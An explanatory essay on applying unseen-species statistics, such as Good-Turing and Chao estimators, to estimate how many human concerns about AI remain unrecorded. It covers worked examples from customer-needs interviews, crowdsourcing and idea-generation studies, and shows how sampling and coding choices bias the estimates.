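# Estimating how many human concerns remain unelicited using unseen-species statistics

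## What is being counted, with data from thirty interviews

Unseen-species statistics is a set of methods for estimating how much a sample has left out. Ecologists developed most of these methods. Someone who traps insects in a forest for a month will miss some species and may want to estimate how many. Linguists have asked how many words an author knew but never used. The same question arises whenever somebody lists what people say they want, need or fear.

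Projects on artificial intelligence now make such lists on a large scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. The company charted thirteen concerns, from unreliability, raised by 26.7% of respondents, to existential risk, raised by 6.7%, and then mentioned a "long tail" of others. The rarest concern it named in that tail, geopolitics, was raised by 2%, or about 1,600 people. A worry voiced by only forty people would not appear in the chart, nor would one that nobody happened to voice that week. Anyone training a model or writing a policy from such a list would want to know what it lacks, and percentages for the common answers are little help with that. It is more useful to record how often each answer came up, including answers that came up only once.

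A *concern* is a distinct value, need, wish or worry, and corresponds to a species in unseen-species statistics. Counting concerns requires a stated rule for deciding when two answers express the same one. *Elicitation* means asking people about their concerns through interviews, surveys, open submissions or deliberation. A *singleton* is a concern recorded exactly once, and a *doubleton* is one recorded exactly twice.

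### Why the rare answers carry the information

Suppose a project interviews thirty people, and each has an even chance of raising a particular concern. The chance that nobody raises it is about one in a billion. Concerns that common are already on the list, and whether fourteen or seventeen people raised one makes no difference to what is missing.

Suppose there are a hundred concerns, and each person interviewed has a one-in-thirty chance of raising any given one. In thirty interviews, about 37 of the concerns should come up once, 19 twice and 8 more often, while the other 36 never come up. The interviewers can count the concerns raised once and those raised twice, and use those counts to estimate how many they missed.

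Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, state that only infrequent species carry more than negligible information about the undetected ones. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) offers a plausible reason. Once a species has turned up at least twice, its share of the sample is probably settling near its true share, while species that have turned up once (singletons) look more like random representatives of the unsampled pool. This reasoning falls short of a proof, and it assumes that the singletons and the missing species are roughly alike. That assumption would fail if each missing concern had a one-in-three-thousand chance of coming up per interview, because thirty interviews would turn up about one in a hundred of them and the singletons would mostly be more common concerns.

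Rare items can make up a large part of a record. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Since nearly half of the words appear only once, he very likely knew others that don't appear in those works.

An unseen concern is also different from an empty category. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted 1,500 written answers about how AI should behave into 51 values, most of which came from an existing codebook. Nine of the 51 appeared in none of the answers. The researchers could see these gaps because the codebook listed each value, whereas unseen-species methods estimate how many concerns are not listed at all.

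### Three quantities that people confuse

In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) uses the story that started the field to distinguish several meanings of "How much is missing?" In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return expedition might find. The answer depends on the length of the return trip. If Corbet goes back to catch a single butterfly, the question is how likely it is to belong to a new species. If he stays forever, the question is how many species there are in total. For any trip in between, the task is to forecast how many new species he would find.

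For concerns, the single butterfly corresponds to the *missing mass*, the probability that the next mention is of a concern not yet recorded. The *coverage* is one minus the missing mass, or the share of all mentions that belongs to concerns already recorded. The trip of ordinary length corresponds to the number of new concerns in a further sample, which is defined only for a specified sample size. The endless trip corresponds to *richness*, the total number of distinct concerns, seen and unseen, that a given way of asking could ever produce.

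Eriksson thinks people sometimes confuse the forecast with the total, and gives an example where the two are entirely separate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators knew the number of victims from other records, but they had to predict how many of those victims the recovered remains represented.

The missing mass and the richness can come apart just as far. Imagine two populations, A and B. In both, twenty common concerns take up 98% of everything people mention, in equal shares. In A the remaining 2% falls evenly on 100 rare concerns, and in B it falls evenly on 2,000. A project records 1,000 random mentions in each. On average it would find this:

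| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns recorded after 1,000 mentions | 38 | 40 |
| Missing mass | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| New concerns in a further 1,000 mentions | 15 | 20 |
| Richness | 120 | 2,020 |
| Concerns still unrecorded | 82 | 1,980 |

In population B, 98 of the next 100 mentions will fit something already on the list, yet the list holds only 40 of the 2,020 concerns. A project that published only the first figure would sound nearly finished. The samples from A and B also look very similar. The project would expect one or two doubletons in A and usually none in B, and a difference that small could easily be luck. This hints that richness is much harder to estimate than the missing mass.

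Which of these a project needs depends on how it will use the list. Someone who wants a model to handle typical complaints needs only population B's missing mass. Someone deciding whether to pay for another thousand answers needs the forecast, and someone claiming to have heard every concern needs the richness. The Good-Turing estimator is for the missing mass, the Chao estimators give a lower bound on the richness, and one way of forecasting uses a Bayesian model called the Pitman-Yor process.

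All three quantities appear on the *accumulation curve*, which plots the number of distinct concerns found against the effort spent finding them. If effort is measured in mentions, the slope at the right-hand end is the missing mass, because it is the probability that the next mention adds a new concern. The forecast is the curve's rise over the next stretch of effort. The richness is the level at which the curve would finally flatten, if it ever does. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses the curve on a database of chants that scholars have been cataloguing since 1993. It distinguishes the current state of the work, shown by the estimated share already catalogued, from its direction, shown by the curve, and the same distinction applies here.

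### Counting mentions or counting people

Concerns can be tallied by mention or by person. *Abundance counts*, written f1, f2 and so on, are the numbers of concerns mentioned exactly once, exactly twice and so on across all interviews. *Incidence counts*, written Q1, Q2 and so on, are the numbers of concerns that exactly one person raised, exactly two people raised and so on, however often each person repeated them.

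The choice can change whether a list of concerns looks complete. Suppose three people are interviewed. The first mentions privacy four times and job loss once, the second mentions job loss once and deepfakes twice, and the third mentions job loss once. If we count mentions, privacy has four, job loss three and deepfakes two, so there are no singletons and the list looks complete. If we count people, job loss has three, but privacy and deepfakes are singletons. The list would have missed either of those concerns if the one person who raised it had not been interviewed.

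Incidence is the better tally for interviews because the independent draws are the people interviewed. A person who has mentioned privacy is likely to mention it again, if only because the interviewer asked a follow-up question, and the repeat is not evidence that anyone else cares. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that live in groups. Chao and Colwell treat each trap, net or timed survey as the randomly sampled unit, and record only whether each species appeared in it. They often prefer such records to head counts, partly because counting a flock or a school may be impractical and partly because mobile animals risk being counted twice. Eriksson gives a similar example, in which several divers report the same fish.

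Interview data form a grid with a row for each concern and a column for each person. Each cell holds a one if the person raised the concern and a zero if not. If we plot the number of distinct concerns against the number of people interviewed, the slope of the curve is the expected number of new concerns per person. This can be greater than one because the next person may raise several new concerns.

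Counting by person does not remove every kind of clustering. Eriksson imagines a region whose animals all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. Counts of earlier catches would give no sign that the cave existed. Similarly, if a community had many concerns of its own and none of its members were interviewed, the interview counts would give no sign of those concerns.

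### Thirty interviews about coolers and picnic baskets

Published counts of this sort are scarce because someone has to mark every concern in every transcript. One data set that has them comes from marketing. Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, wanted to know how many customers a firm must interview before it can trust its list of needs. They defined a *need* as a description, in the customer's own words, of a benefit the product should provide. For example, a computer user might need lines on the screen to look straight, with no stair-step effect. A particular type of monitor would count as a solution rather than a need.

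The thirty interviews were with potential customers for portable devices for carrying and storing food (coolers, picnic baskets, knapsacks, bike bags). Interviews of this kind are one on one and usually last about an hour. The interviewer asks the customer to picture real and hypothetical occasions, and keeps probing until it seems the customer has no more needs to mention. The work was part of Griffin's doctoral thesis, according to Hauser's *Note on the Voice of the Customer*.

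Seven "analysts" then read the transcripts: an expert in qualitative research, two undergraduates, and four engineering teams that would later use the results. The students and teams had about half an hour's training. Each analyst identified between 45% and 68% of the needs, with an average of 54%, and the expert was near the bottom of that range. The researchers merged the seven sets of findings, removed redundancies, and recorded which customers had voiced each of the 220 remaining needs.

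| Customers who voiced the need | Number of needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 (Q1) |
| 2 | 43 (Q2) |
| 3 | 29 (Q3) |
| 4 or more | 110 |
| Total | 220 |

One need came from 24 of the thirty customers, while half of the needs on the list each came from three or fewer. Doubletons outnumber singletons, whereas among Shakespeare's words singletons outnumber doubletons by more than three to one. These counts depend partly on the analysts. A need that two customers voiced becomes a singleton if every analyst overlooks one of the two passages, and a single analyst would have found only about half as many needs.

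Griffin and Hauser also drew the accumulation curve. Its shape depends on the order of the interviews, so they averaged it over 70,000 random orderings of the thirty customers. On average, twenty interviews yielded over 90% of the needs that all thirty did, which is consistent with the counts in the table. Dropping ten customers at random loses a third of the 38 singletons (about 13 needs), about one in ten of the 43 doubletons (four or five), and roughly one of the 29 needs voiced by three customers. Almost no other needs are lost, so between 91% and 92% of the list remains. Only a need that no other customer voiced can still be new at the thirtieth interview, so that interview added an average of 38/30, or about 1.3 needs. The 90% is a share of the needs that these thirty customers voiced, and doesn't measure how many a thirty-first would have added.

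### How far a picnic basket resembles a concern about AI

Customer needs and human concerns both exist only in what people say. Each person offers several, and somebody has to interpret their words before there is anything to count. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2025) points out that customers rarely state their needs clearly. In one example, a reviewer complained that a new toothbrush had lost its 30-second timer, and the analyst restated this as a need to know how long to spend on each step of oral care. A complaint that a chatbot made up a citation needs the same kind of interpretation before it can become a concern.

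Rarity also means something similar in both fields. Griffin and Hauser describe "exciting" needs, which few customers voice, usually because they don't consider them realistic, but which most recognise as important once somebody points them out. Their example is Kao's Attack, a concentrated laundry detergent that took up far less space in Japanese homes and shops. A list of hopes and fears about AI could be missing similar items, and their rarity in the record would be a poor guide to their importance.

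Customer needs and concerns about AI are less alike in scope. People do a limited number of things with a cooler, and Griffin and Hauser interviewed potential buyers of one product category. Hauser warns that even within that category, the findings apply to each market segment separately, and very different segments may each need 10 to 20 interviews. AI's uses have no such limit and keep changing, and the relevant population may be everybody.

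People also want opposite things from AI, which they seldom do from picnic baskets. Of the 229 respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data who brought up whether an AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 wanted the opposite and 22 were mixed or unclear. Before researchers can count concerns, they have to decide whether these opposing wishes are one concern or two.

The studies differ most in how deeply they questioned people. The 1,500 respondents wrote an average of 40 words each, and the researchers interpreted their answers as "top of mind" preferences. Griffin and Hauser's customers had an interviewer who kept asking until they had nothing more to add. Because richness depends on how people are asked, the total to be estimated would differ between thirty long interviews and 1,500 short answers even if the same people had given both.

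## Collecting answers so that repeats carry information

If only one person in thirty raises a concern, it is probably rare, provided the other twenty-nine could have raised it too. If the interviewer steered them away from it, or they saw it on a shared list and didn't bother to repeat it, it would be a singleton however many people hold it. Unseen-species estimators don't correct for these effects, so a project has to plan its collection to avoid them.

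### What the estimators assume

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual model for incidence counts. The paper is about software testing, where parts of a program take the place of species, but the same model applies to concerns and people. Each concern has its own probability, p, that a randomly chosen person raises it, and each person raises it or not independently of the others. The chance that none of n people raises the concern is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

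The tosses have to be independent, so people must answer before they see or hear what others said, and the thirtieth interviewee must get the same questions as the first. Ten colleagues from one office have probably discussed the subject, so their answers are not independent either. In the model, one person's concerns are also unrelated to each other, but in practice they seldom are. Somebody who worries about deepfakes, for example, probably worries about scams too. This dependence matters less because it makes the numbers of singletons and doubletons more variable without changing their averages.

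The probability p also has to stay the same throughout, so the project must ask one population in one way during one period. It must also define what falls inside the subject. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, discuss the same problem of scope for large databases of facts. Albert Einstein played the violin, but nobody can count all his hobbies without first defining "hobby" clearly enough to decide whether going for walks and eating chocolate qualify.

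Every concern that the total is meant to include must also have a p above zero. If p is zero, the concern will be missed no matter how many people take part.

### Concerns that have no chance of coming up

Suppose again that there are a hundred concerns, and each person has a one-in-thirty chance of raising any one of them. About 64 should come up in thirty interviews. Now suppose one person in ten belongs to a community with 30 further concerns of its own, and each member has a one-in-three chance of raising any one of these. The project recruits in a language that the community doesn't read, and interviews none of its members.

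The expected counts are still 37 singletons and 19 doubletons, and they would be the same whether the community had 300 concerns of its own or none. Even a perfect estimator would put the richness at 100 instead of 130. The missing mass would also be underestimated, because unrecorded concerns would make up about 36% of mentions among the people the project can reach, but 51% across the whole population.

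Averaged over the whole population, each of the 30 concerns has the same one-in-thirty chance of coming up in an interview as each of the other hundred, so thirty interviews with a random sample should have found about 19 of them. Doing more interviews with the same recruitment makes the error harder to notice. After 150 interviews, fewer than one of the hundred general concerns would remain unseen, so the list would look complete even though 30 concerns were missing.

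This failure always makes the estimated richness too low. The counts don't show it, so the project has to check for it by comparing the participants with a census or with records of who uses the product. The remedy is to recruit from each group and make a separate estimate for it. Three interviews with members of the community should turn up about 21 of the 30 concerns, and the repeats among them would help to estimate the other nine. Ten interviews should leave less than one concern unseen on average. The project can't just add the groups' totals, because the groups share many concerns.

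The arithmetic is the same for concerns that people hold but don't voice. In medicine, *Describing the factors that influence the process of making a shared-agenda* uses the term "hidden agenda" for whatever a patient wanted to discuss but didn't tell the doctor. The format of the consultation may be partly responsible. According to *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, an acute consultation is organised around one chief problem, while patients often arrive with several. Researchers and professional guidance recommend asking for the whole agenda at the start. A web form with one small text box resembles such a consultation, and a project could follow the same advice by asking people to list all their concerns before explaining any of them.

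People don't mention some other concerns because they cannot put them into words or think them unrealistic, as with Griffin and Hauser's "exciting" needs. They leave out others because the question doesn't cover them. For example, a person who is asked how a chatbot should behave has little reason to mention data centres or electricity bills.

The richness estimate may still be correct in these cases, because richness covers only the concerns that a given way of asking could ever produce. Reading it as the number of concerns people have is a mistake. A second way of asking, such as an anonymous form or a differently worded question, can reveal concerns that the first could not. If the first method's estimated missing mass is 2%, but 15% of the mentions under the second method are of concerns not on the list, the first method was probably keeping some concerns out.

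### Participants who see earlier answers

On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements and vote on those of others. Someone with a concern may find it already listed and vote for it instead of writing their own statement. That repeat goes unrecorded, which makes the list look less complete than it is. Seeing the existing statement may also prompt someone to write a similar one that they might not have volunteered, and this extra repeat makes the list look more complete than it is.

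Both effects appear in work on crowdsourcing. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid workers one cent for each item they named from sets such as US states, United Nations member countries and ice cream flavours, then used the repeats to estimate the size of each set. In most of the work, workers did not see each other's answers. The researchers also explored a "negative suggest" screen, which showed the existing answers and blocked duplicates. This may help a list grow, but it makes every accepted answer a singleton, so researchers can no longer tell from the counts whether the list is nearly complete or barely begun.

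Some workers copied answers from lists on the web, which the researchers call *list walking*. In one of the United Nations runs, copied sequences at times made up more than 40% of the answers. After 600 answers, the estimate was still 40 short of the true total of 192 countries. Workers even copied ice cream flavours, and the researchers traced some answers to a university creamery's list and to a list of the "15 most popular" flavours.

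They detected it by looking for workers who gave the same answers in the same order. Some agreement would happen anyway because popular answers tend to come first, so they considered an extreme case in which one answer always has an 80% chance of coming next. Even then, the chance that three given workers all give the same seven answers in the most likely order is 0.8 to the power 21, or just under 1%. Their full test also used how often each answer appeared in each position, and treated a sequence as copied when its probability fell below 1%. For written concerns, a similar sign of copying would be several submissions that make the same points in the same order, perhaps taken from a campaign's template letter or a chatbot's reply.

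The simplest remedy is to collect a first round of answers privately and estimate from that round alone. The project can then show everyone the list and invite additions. Votes on Polis don't replace the lost repeats, because they measure how many of those who saw a statement agree with it, and people agree with many things they would never have brought up.

### Interviewers who probe for something new

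An interviewer who remembers earlier interviews can suppress repeats, just as a shared list can. Suppose interviewers working through the hundred concerns steered every participant away from anything already raised. All 64 concerns found would be singletons, so the estimated chance that the next mention is new would be 100%, although the true chance would still be about 36%. Suppressing repeats therefore makes the estimates of what is missing too high.

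Probing can also bias the estimates downward. Software testers face a similar problem in *greybox fuzzing*, where a tool feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and makes variations on any that reach new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* concludes that estimators designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the chance of further discoveries. An engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than they indicate. Similarly, when one participant mentions medical records, an interviewer who follows leads asks the next about them. Concerns that had almost no chance of coming up before now have a good one, and the earlier counts don't reflect that change.

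It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) found reasonably low bias when he tested the estimators on a fuzzer of this kind, which he ran on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. Attanayake and colleagues have published a plan to settle part of the question using artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

After their study of coolers, Griffin and Hauser analysed research for a manufacturer of complex office equipment. A market research firm had held nine one-hour interviews and eight two-hour focus groups, from which six professionals drew up a list of 230 needs. Griffin and Hauser explain that by then interviewers tried to keep track of the needs earlier customers had voiced and to focus their questions on finding new ones. They estimated that the study had found 98% of all needs, compared with 90% for the thirty interviews about coolers.

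Their model gives each need its own chance of coming up in an interview and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one with two parameters, a and b. The expected share of needs still missing after n interviews is a product of n factors:

b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

Each factor is closer to one than the last, because the needs still missing are increasingly those that are hard to elicit. For the office equipment, a was 1.88 and b was 2.88. Griffin and Hauser counted each focus group as two interviews, so n was 25, and the product is 1.7%.

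Suppressed repeats can't explain the high figure, since they would have pushed it down. The suppression also seems to have been weak. If interviewers had kept customers away from every need already voiced, the nine interviews could have averaged at most 11% of the list each, but they averaged 33%. Two interviews together found 51%, so a typical pair had 15% of the list in common.

The focus groups are a bigger worry. They supplied more than half of the voicings, and Griffin and Hauser mention an earlier warning that such groups tend to bring out beliefs their members share at the expense of those only some hold. That would add repeats of common needs and make the list look more complete than it is. The units are also a problem. The fitted parameters imply that an average "interview" voices 39% of all needs, which is too high for the one-on-one interviews but about right for the average of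 all seventeen sessions. If the sessions were the units, n should be 17 and the estimate falls to about 97%, which would mean eight missing needs instead of the four implied by the published figure.

So the 98% is believable, give or take a few, as a description of the needs that these customers readily voiced in these sessions. It is weak evidence about needs that the interviewers' leads had not yet reached. Griffin and Hauser caution that the difference from the cooler study may come from the product category. Interviewing ten more customers to see whether they raise four new needs or forty would be a direct test.

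A project can check whether its interviews suppress repeats by counting how many already-listed concerns each person raises. If the interviews are independent, that number should rise, on average, as the list grows. If it stalls or falls, the interviewers are probably steering people away from concerns already on the list. Interviewers can still probe for new concerns if they begin every interview with the same open questions, take the counts from that part alone, and list the concerns found by later probing separately. For focus groups, the sampling unit should be the group, because its members hear one another.

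### Contributors with very many answers

Most people don't give the same answer twice, so a worker who gives a large share of the answers distorts the estimate. Trushkowsky and colleagues call such workers *streakers*. If only one worker answers and names a hundred countries, all hundred are singletons, and the estimated total is infinite. In a simulation, the distortion became minimal once more than nine or ten workers contributed, but on the real platform a few people often did most of the work. Their bursts of new answers pushed the estimates too high in several of the United Nations runs.

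*Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) isolates the effect in a simulation with 100 items. After 160 answers from ordinary contributors, one streaker named all 100. The list was then complete, but the standard estimators still greatly overestimated the total. A method that simulated how the contributors had produced their answers was much more accurate.

Trushkowsky and colleagues tried two kinds of cap. The first limited each worker to the average number of answers given by the ten most prolific workers, but never removed more than 40% of anyone's answers. This helped early on but could backfire, because deleting one of two matching answers turns a doubleton into a singleton. The second cap removed only a streaker's excess singletons and worked better, but it was less suitable for forecasting. Streakers are part of the reason new answers keep arriving,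 so forecasts made with the cap tended to be too low.

In a public consultation on AI, the streaker might be an organisation whose long submission raises forty concerns that nobody else mentions. Listing the singletons by contributor would show this. Counting each contributor as one draw reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With thirty contributors and no other singletons, the expected number of new concerns from the next contributor is 40/30, or about 1.3. That average may be right, but it could come from one contributor in thirty raising forty new concerns and the rest raising none. A project should recompute its estimates without its most prolific contributor and report both versions if they differ much.

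### Concerns that arise later

An estimate of richness applies to the period in which the project collected its answers, since people can't complain about a product that doesn't exist yet. If new concerns keep appearing, the estimate will be too low for any later date. Collecting answers for a whole year doesn't solve this, and the total will then include concerns that people had given up by the end of the year.

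Interview dates can reveal both kinds of change. If nothing changed during collection, each singleton is equally likely to have come from any of the interviews. A cluster of singletons in the final weeks suggests that new concerns were arising, and a cluster at the start suggests that old ones were fading. The remedy is to collect over a short period, date the estimate, and ask a new sample the same questions later.

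### Comparing two independent channels

Several of these failures affect one way of collecting answers more than another, so it helps to use two and see how far their lists overlap. Ecologists do this with animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. The calculation is known as the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*:

total ≈ (number in first sample × number in second sample) / number in both

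Suppose interviews find 80 concerns, open submissions find 60, and 40 are on both lists. The submissions include half of the interview concerns. If they also include half of all concerns, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 100, so about 20 are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that a concern's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. Common concerns break this assumption because they tend to appear on both. For example, if both channels always find the same 40 common concerns, and each finds a random tenth of 200 rare ones, each list has 60 concerns and 42 are on both. The formula then gives a total of 86, but the true total is 240. If the two channels attract people with different concerns, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The estimate is also only rough when fewer than ten concerns are on both lists.

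Timoshenko and Hauser (2018) have data of the right form. Professional analysts used interviews to list customers' needs for oral care products, then coded 12,000 sentences from online reviews and similar material for both listed and new needs. The reviews were at least as valuable a source as the interviews. However, analysts who know the first list may recognise its items more readily in the second source, which would inflate the overlap. To avoid this, separate teams could code the two sources and match their lists afterwards.

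A second channel can also reveal the community whose 30 concerns the interviews never reached. Suppose the interviews found 50 of the 100 general concerns and none of the community's. A second channel, open to everybody, finds a random 65 of all 130 concerns. The two lists share 25 concerns, so the estimate is 50 × 65 / 25 = 130, which is the correct total. The estimate works however selective the first channel is, as long as the second is equally likely to find every concern. If the second channel also fails to reach the community, it finds 50 concerns, the overlap is still 25, and the estimate is only 100.

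## Deciding when two answers express the same concern

One person complains that a chatbot invented a citation, another that it got a drug dose wrong, and a third that its answers can't be trusted. The coder, who sorts answers into concerns, could record one concern raised by three people or three singletons, which are concerns raised by only one person. Because estimates of how many concerns remain unelicited depend mostly on the number of singletons, the way the coder groups answers can affect the result more than the choice of estimator.

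Griffin and Hauser's interviews about coolers and picnic baskets show how much coding decisions can change the estimate. They counted 38 needs voiced by one customer (singletons) and 43 voiced by two (doubletons). The Chao estimators put the number of unseen needs at roughly the square of the number of singletons divided by twice the number of doubletons, which is about 17 here. If a stricter coder had split 20 of the doubletons into pairs of different needs, the list would grow only from 220 needs to 240, but it would have 78 singletons and 23 doubletons, and the estimate of unseen needs would rise to about 130. A more lenient coder who merged 20 of the original singletons into ten doubletons would lower the estimate to about 3.

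### How many ideas are in 1,368 ideas?

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, faced this problem when they tried to estimate how many distinct ideas a group of people could ever produce. Their data were five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, including one for a service that would seat single airline passengers together. Students in innovation and product development courses wrote the ideas, typically five each, without seeing anyone else's.

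Each of 230 raters read a list of roughly 75 ideas, grouped the similar ones, and then marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". This replaced comparing every pair of ideas within each set, which would have taken about 200,000 judgments, or 2,500 hours with three raters per pair. Each pair of ideas appeared together on about four lists. Two ideas counted as the same under a strict threshold if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had marked them as identical, and under a loose threshold if at least 50% had. With four raters, the strict threshold requires three votes and the loose one requires two.

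Some raters grouped ideas too loosely. One put 49 ideas into a single "identical" group, so Kornish and Ulrich discarded the largest 5% of groups in each set. Matches also formed chains, in which the first idea matched the second and the second matched the third, but the first and third had little in common. One chain ran from a backpack with an umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. To avoid counting a chain as one idea, Kornish and Ulrich required every member of a group to match every other member.

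They then assumed that there are T possible ideas, all equally likely. The chance that N attempts all miss a particular idea is about e^(−N/T), so the expected number of distinct ideas, u, is:

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

Since N and u are known, we can solve the equation for T. Kornish and Ulrich published totals for the strict threshold. The loose-threshold totals below come from putting their counts into the same formula.

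| Set | Ideas (N) | Distinct, strict | Total (T), strict | Distinct, loose | Total (T), loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 191 | 577 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 216 | 854 |
| New products I | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 252 | 1,008 |
| New products II | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 231 | 645 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 216 | 399 |

Lowering the threshold for a match from three votes to two cuts the estimated totals by between 52% and 73%, because the estimates depend on a small number of repeats. For example, the 232 ideas for new ventures form 26,796 pairs. If any two ideas match with probability 1/T, where T is the total, then 12 repeats give an estimate of about 2,200, while 41 repeats, a difference of a few dozen borderline judgments, give about 650.

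Changing the estimator makes much less difference to these totals. When Kornish and Ulrich dropped the assumption that all ideas are equally likely, their totals rose by between 4% and 10%. Chao1, applied to the strict counts for new ventures (208 ideas that occur once and 12 that occur twice), gives about 2,015 instead of 2,165. This comparison may understate the estimator's effect, because both alternatives rely on the frequencies in the sample and could miss a long tail of very rare ideas. In all five sets, the loose total lies below the published interval. For new ventures, the loose total is 577 and the 95% interval runs from 1,205 to 3,704. These intervals account for chance in which ideas the students had, but not for disagreement about which ideas are the same.

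### Coarse lists look nearly complete

Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas more broadly, first by shared need and then by general category. For example, a travel jewellery case and a compact traveller's kit share the need to carry particular items on a trip, while a category might be travel. The results for the 232 new ventures at each level of grouping follow, and the two broader totals include the adjustment for unequal probabilities.

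| Grain | Found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical ideas, strict | 220 | 2,165 | 10% |
| Identical ideas, loose | 191 | 577 | 33% |
| Shared need | 110 | 158 | 70% |
| Shared category | 69 | 82 | 84% |

The same collection can be a tenth complete or more than four-fifths complete, depending on how finely we distinguish concerns, and both figures are correct. Broad categories are enough for choosing chapter headings for a report on public attitudes to AI, so collection can stop fairly soon. But someone writing test cases for a chatbot needs to treat invented citations and wrong drug doses as separate problems, and at that level of detail, the list may still be missing most concerns.

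Dividing ideas more finely doesn't necessarily capture better ones. Kornish and Ulrich had the students rate one another's proposals, and ideas that resembled fewer others were not significantly more valuable in any of their ten tests and were significantly less valuable in five. Their study was about products, though, and a concern that only a few people share can still be serious for them.

If answers are divided too finely, the data give almost no information about the total. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied species estimates to short instructions that might improve a language model's performance, such as "no filler words". For each of five benchmarks, a model proposed 180 instructions in three runs of 60. Two instructions counted as the same if they shared enough words, measured by the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of shared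 words divided by the number of distinct words across both instructions.

When a match required an index of at least 0.5, nearly every instruction counted as a separate species, and the estimated chance that the next instruction would be new stayed close to 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 produced finite estimates from the same instructions. Chao1 gave about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether such a collection saturates (stops yielding anything new) depends on how finely its items are distinguished, not on the task. Their estimates also depended on the source of the instructions. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 with a small model and 1,061 with a stronger one. Leaving out one of the small model's three runs gave estimates from 159 to 498, depending on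 the run.

Word overlap is a poor way to decide whether two answers express the same concern. "AI will take my job" and "I'm afraid of being replaced at work" have no words in common, so they would count as two concerns at either grain. Spangher and colleagues point out that unmerged paraphrases inflate the number of singletons, so they treat their novelty curves as upper bounds. Word overlap can also merge different concerns. "AI will take my job" and "AI will take my data" share four of their six distinct words, so they would count as one concern at either grain.

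### Passages that coders overlook

A good rule doesn't help if the coder never notices the answer. Griffin and Hauser's seven analysts, for example, found on average only about half of the needs in the cooler interviews. The engineering teams found the most, and the expert found fewer than the students. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have preconceptions about what counts as a need and so miss surprising ones.

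They estimated the analysts' combined coverage with the same kind of model they used for customers, treating each analyst as a draw. They estimated that all seven together found 99% of the needs in the transcripts. The fitted model implies 78% for two analysts and 95% for four, so most of the gain comes from the first few.

The effect of coders' oversights on an estimate of missing concerns depends on their cause. If coders miss passages at random, every concern has a lower chance of entering the record, much as if the project had collected less material. The list is shorter, but the counts reflect this, so the estimators can partly allow for it. But if a coder never recognises a certain kind of concern, the counts provide no more evidence of it than of the concerns of people the project never reached. The best protection is to use coders with different backgrounds, because they are less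 likely to miss the same kinds of concern.

### False singletons

A coder can also record a concern as new when it is already on the list. Microbiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many kinds of microbe a sample contains. They read the sample's DNA and group sequences that are similar enough. If the sequencing machine misreads a few letters, a known microbe can look like a new one. The same misreading rarely happens twice, so the false kind is usually a singleton.

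Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, simulated communities of 2,000 species in which one read in ten became a false new species. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it generally fell once the sample was large enough. If one in ten mentions of a concern became a false singleton, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass could not fall below 10%, however many people took part. A project can watch for this by plotting the number of singletons as answers come in, although a long list of real but rare concerns can also keep the number rising for a long time.

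Chiu and Chao's correction discards the observed number of singletons and estimates it from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times:

f1 ≈ 2f2²/(3f3) + 2f2 × (f2/(3f3) − f3/(4f4))

The first term is a lower bound on the number of singletons to expect given the observed f2 and f3. The second term estimates how far that bound falls short. In one sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, f2, f3 and f4 were 605, 129 and 41. The formula gives 2,831 singletons, but 8,025 were observed. Using the lower figure reduces the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 kinds to 10,261.

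Nobody knows the true number for that sample, and two other methods gave 1,990 and 846,113. In the simulations, where the true number of singletons was known, the corrected count was close to it. The corrected count was too low in smaller samples when some species were far more common than others.

The first term also gives a quick check on the cooler interviews. With a small adjustment for the sample of thirty, it implies at least 41 singletons. Griffin and Hauser found 38, so there is no sign of a surplus. Removing redundant needs before counting probably helped prevent one.

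Most collections of concerns are too small for the full correction. If five concerns came up twice, four came up three times and one came up four times, the formula would give −1.7 singletons. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect DNA, describes adjusting the method because sparse samples could produce negative results. On Kornish and Ulrich's strict counts for new ventures, the formula would divide by zero because no idea there occurs three times. The formula also assumes that errors affect only singletons, but a coder who uses two labels for one common concern distorts the higher counts as well.

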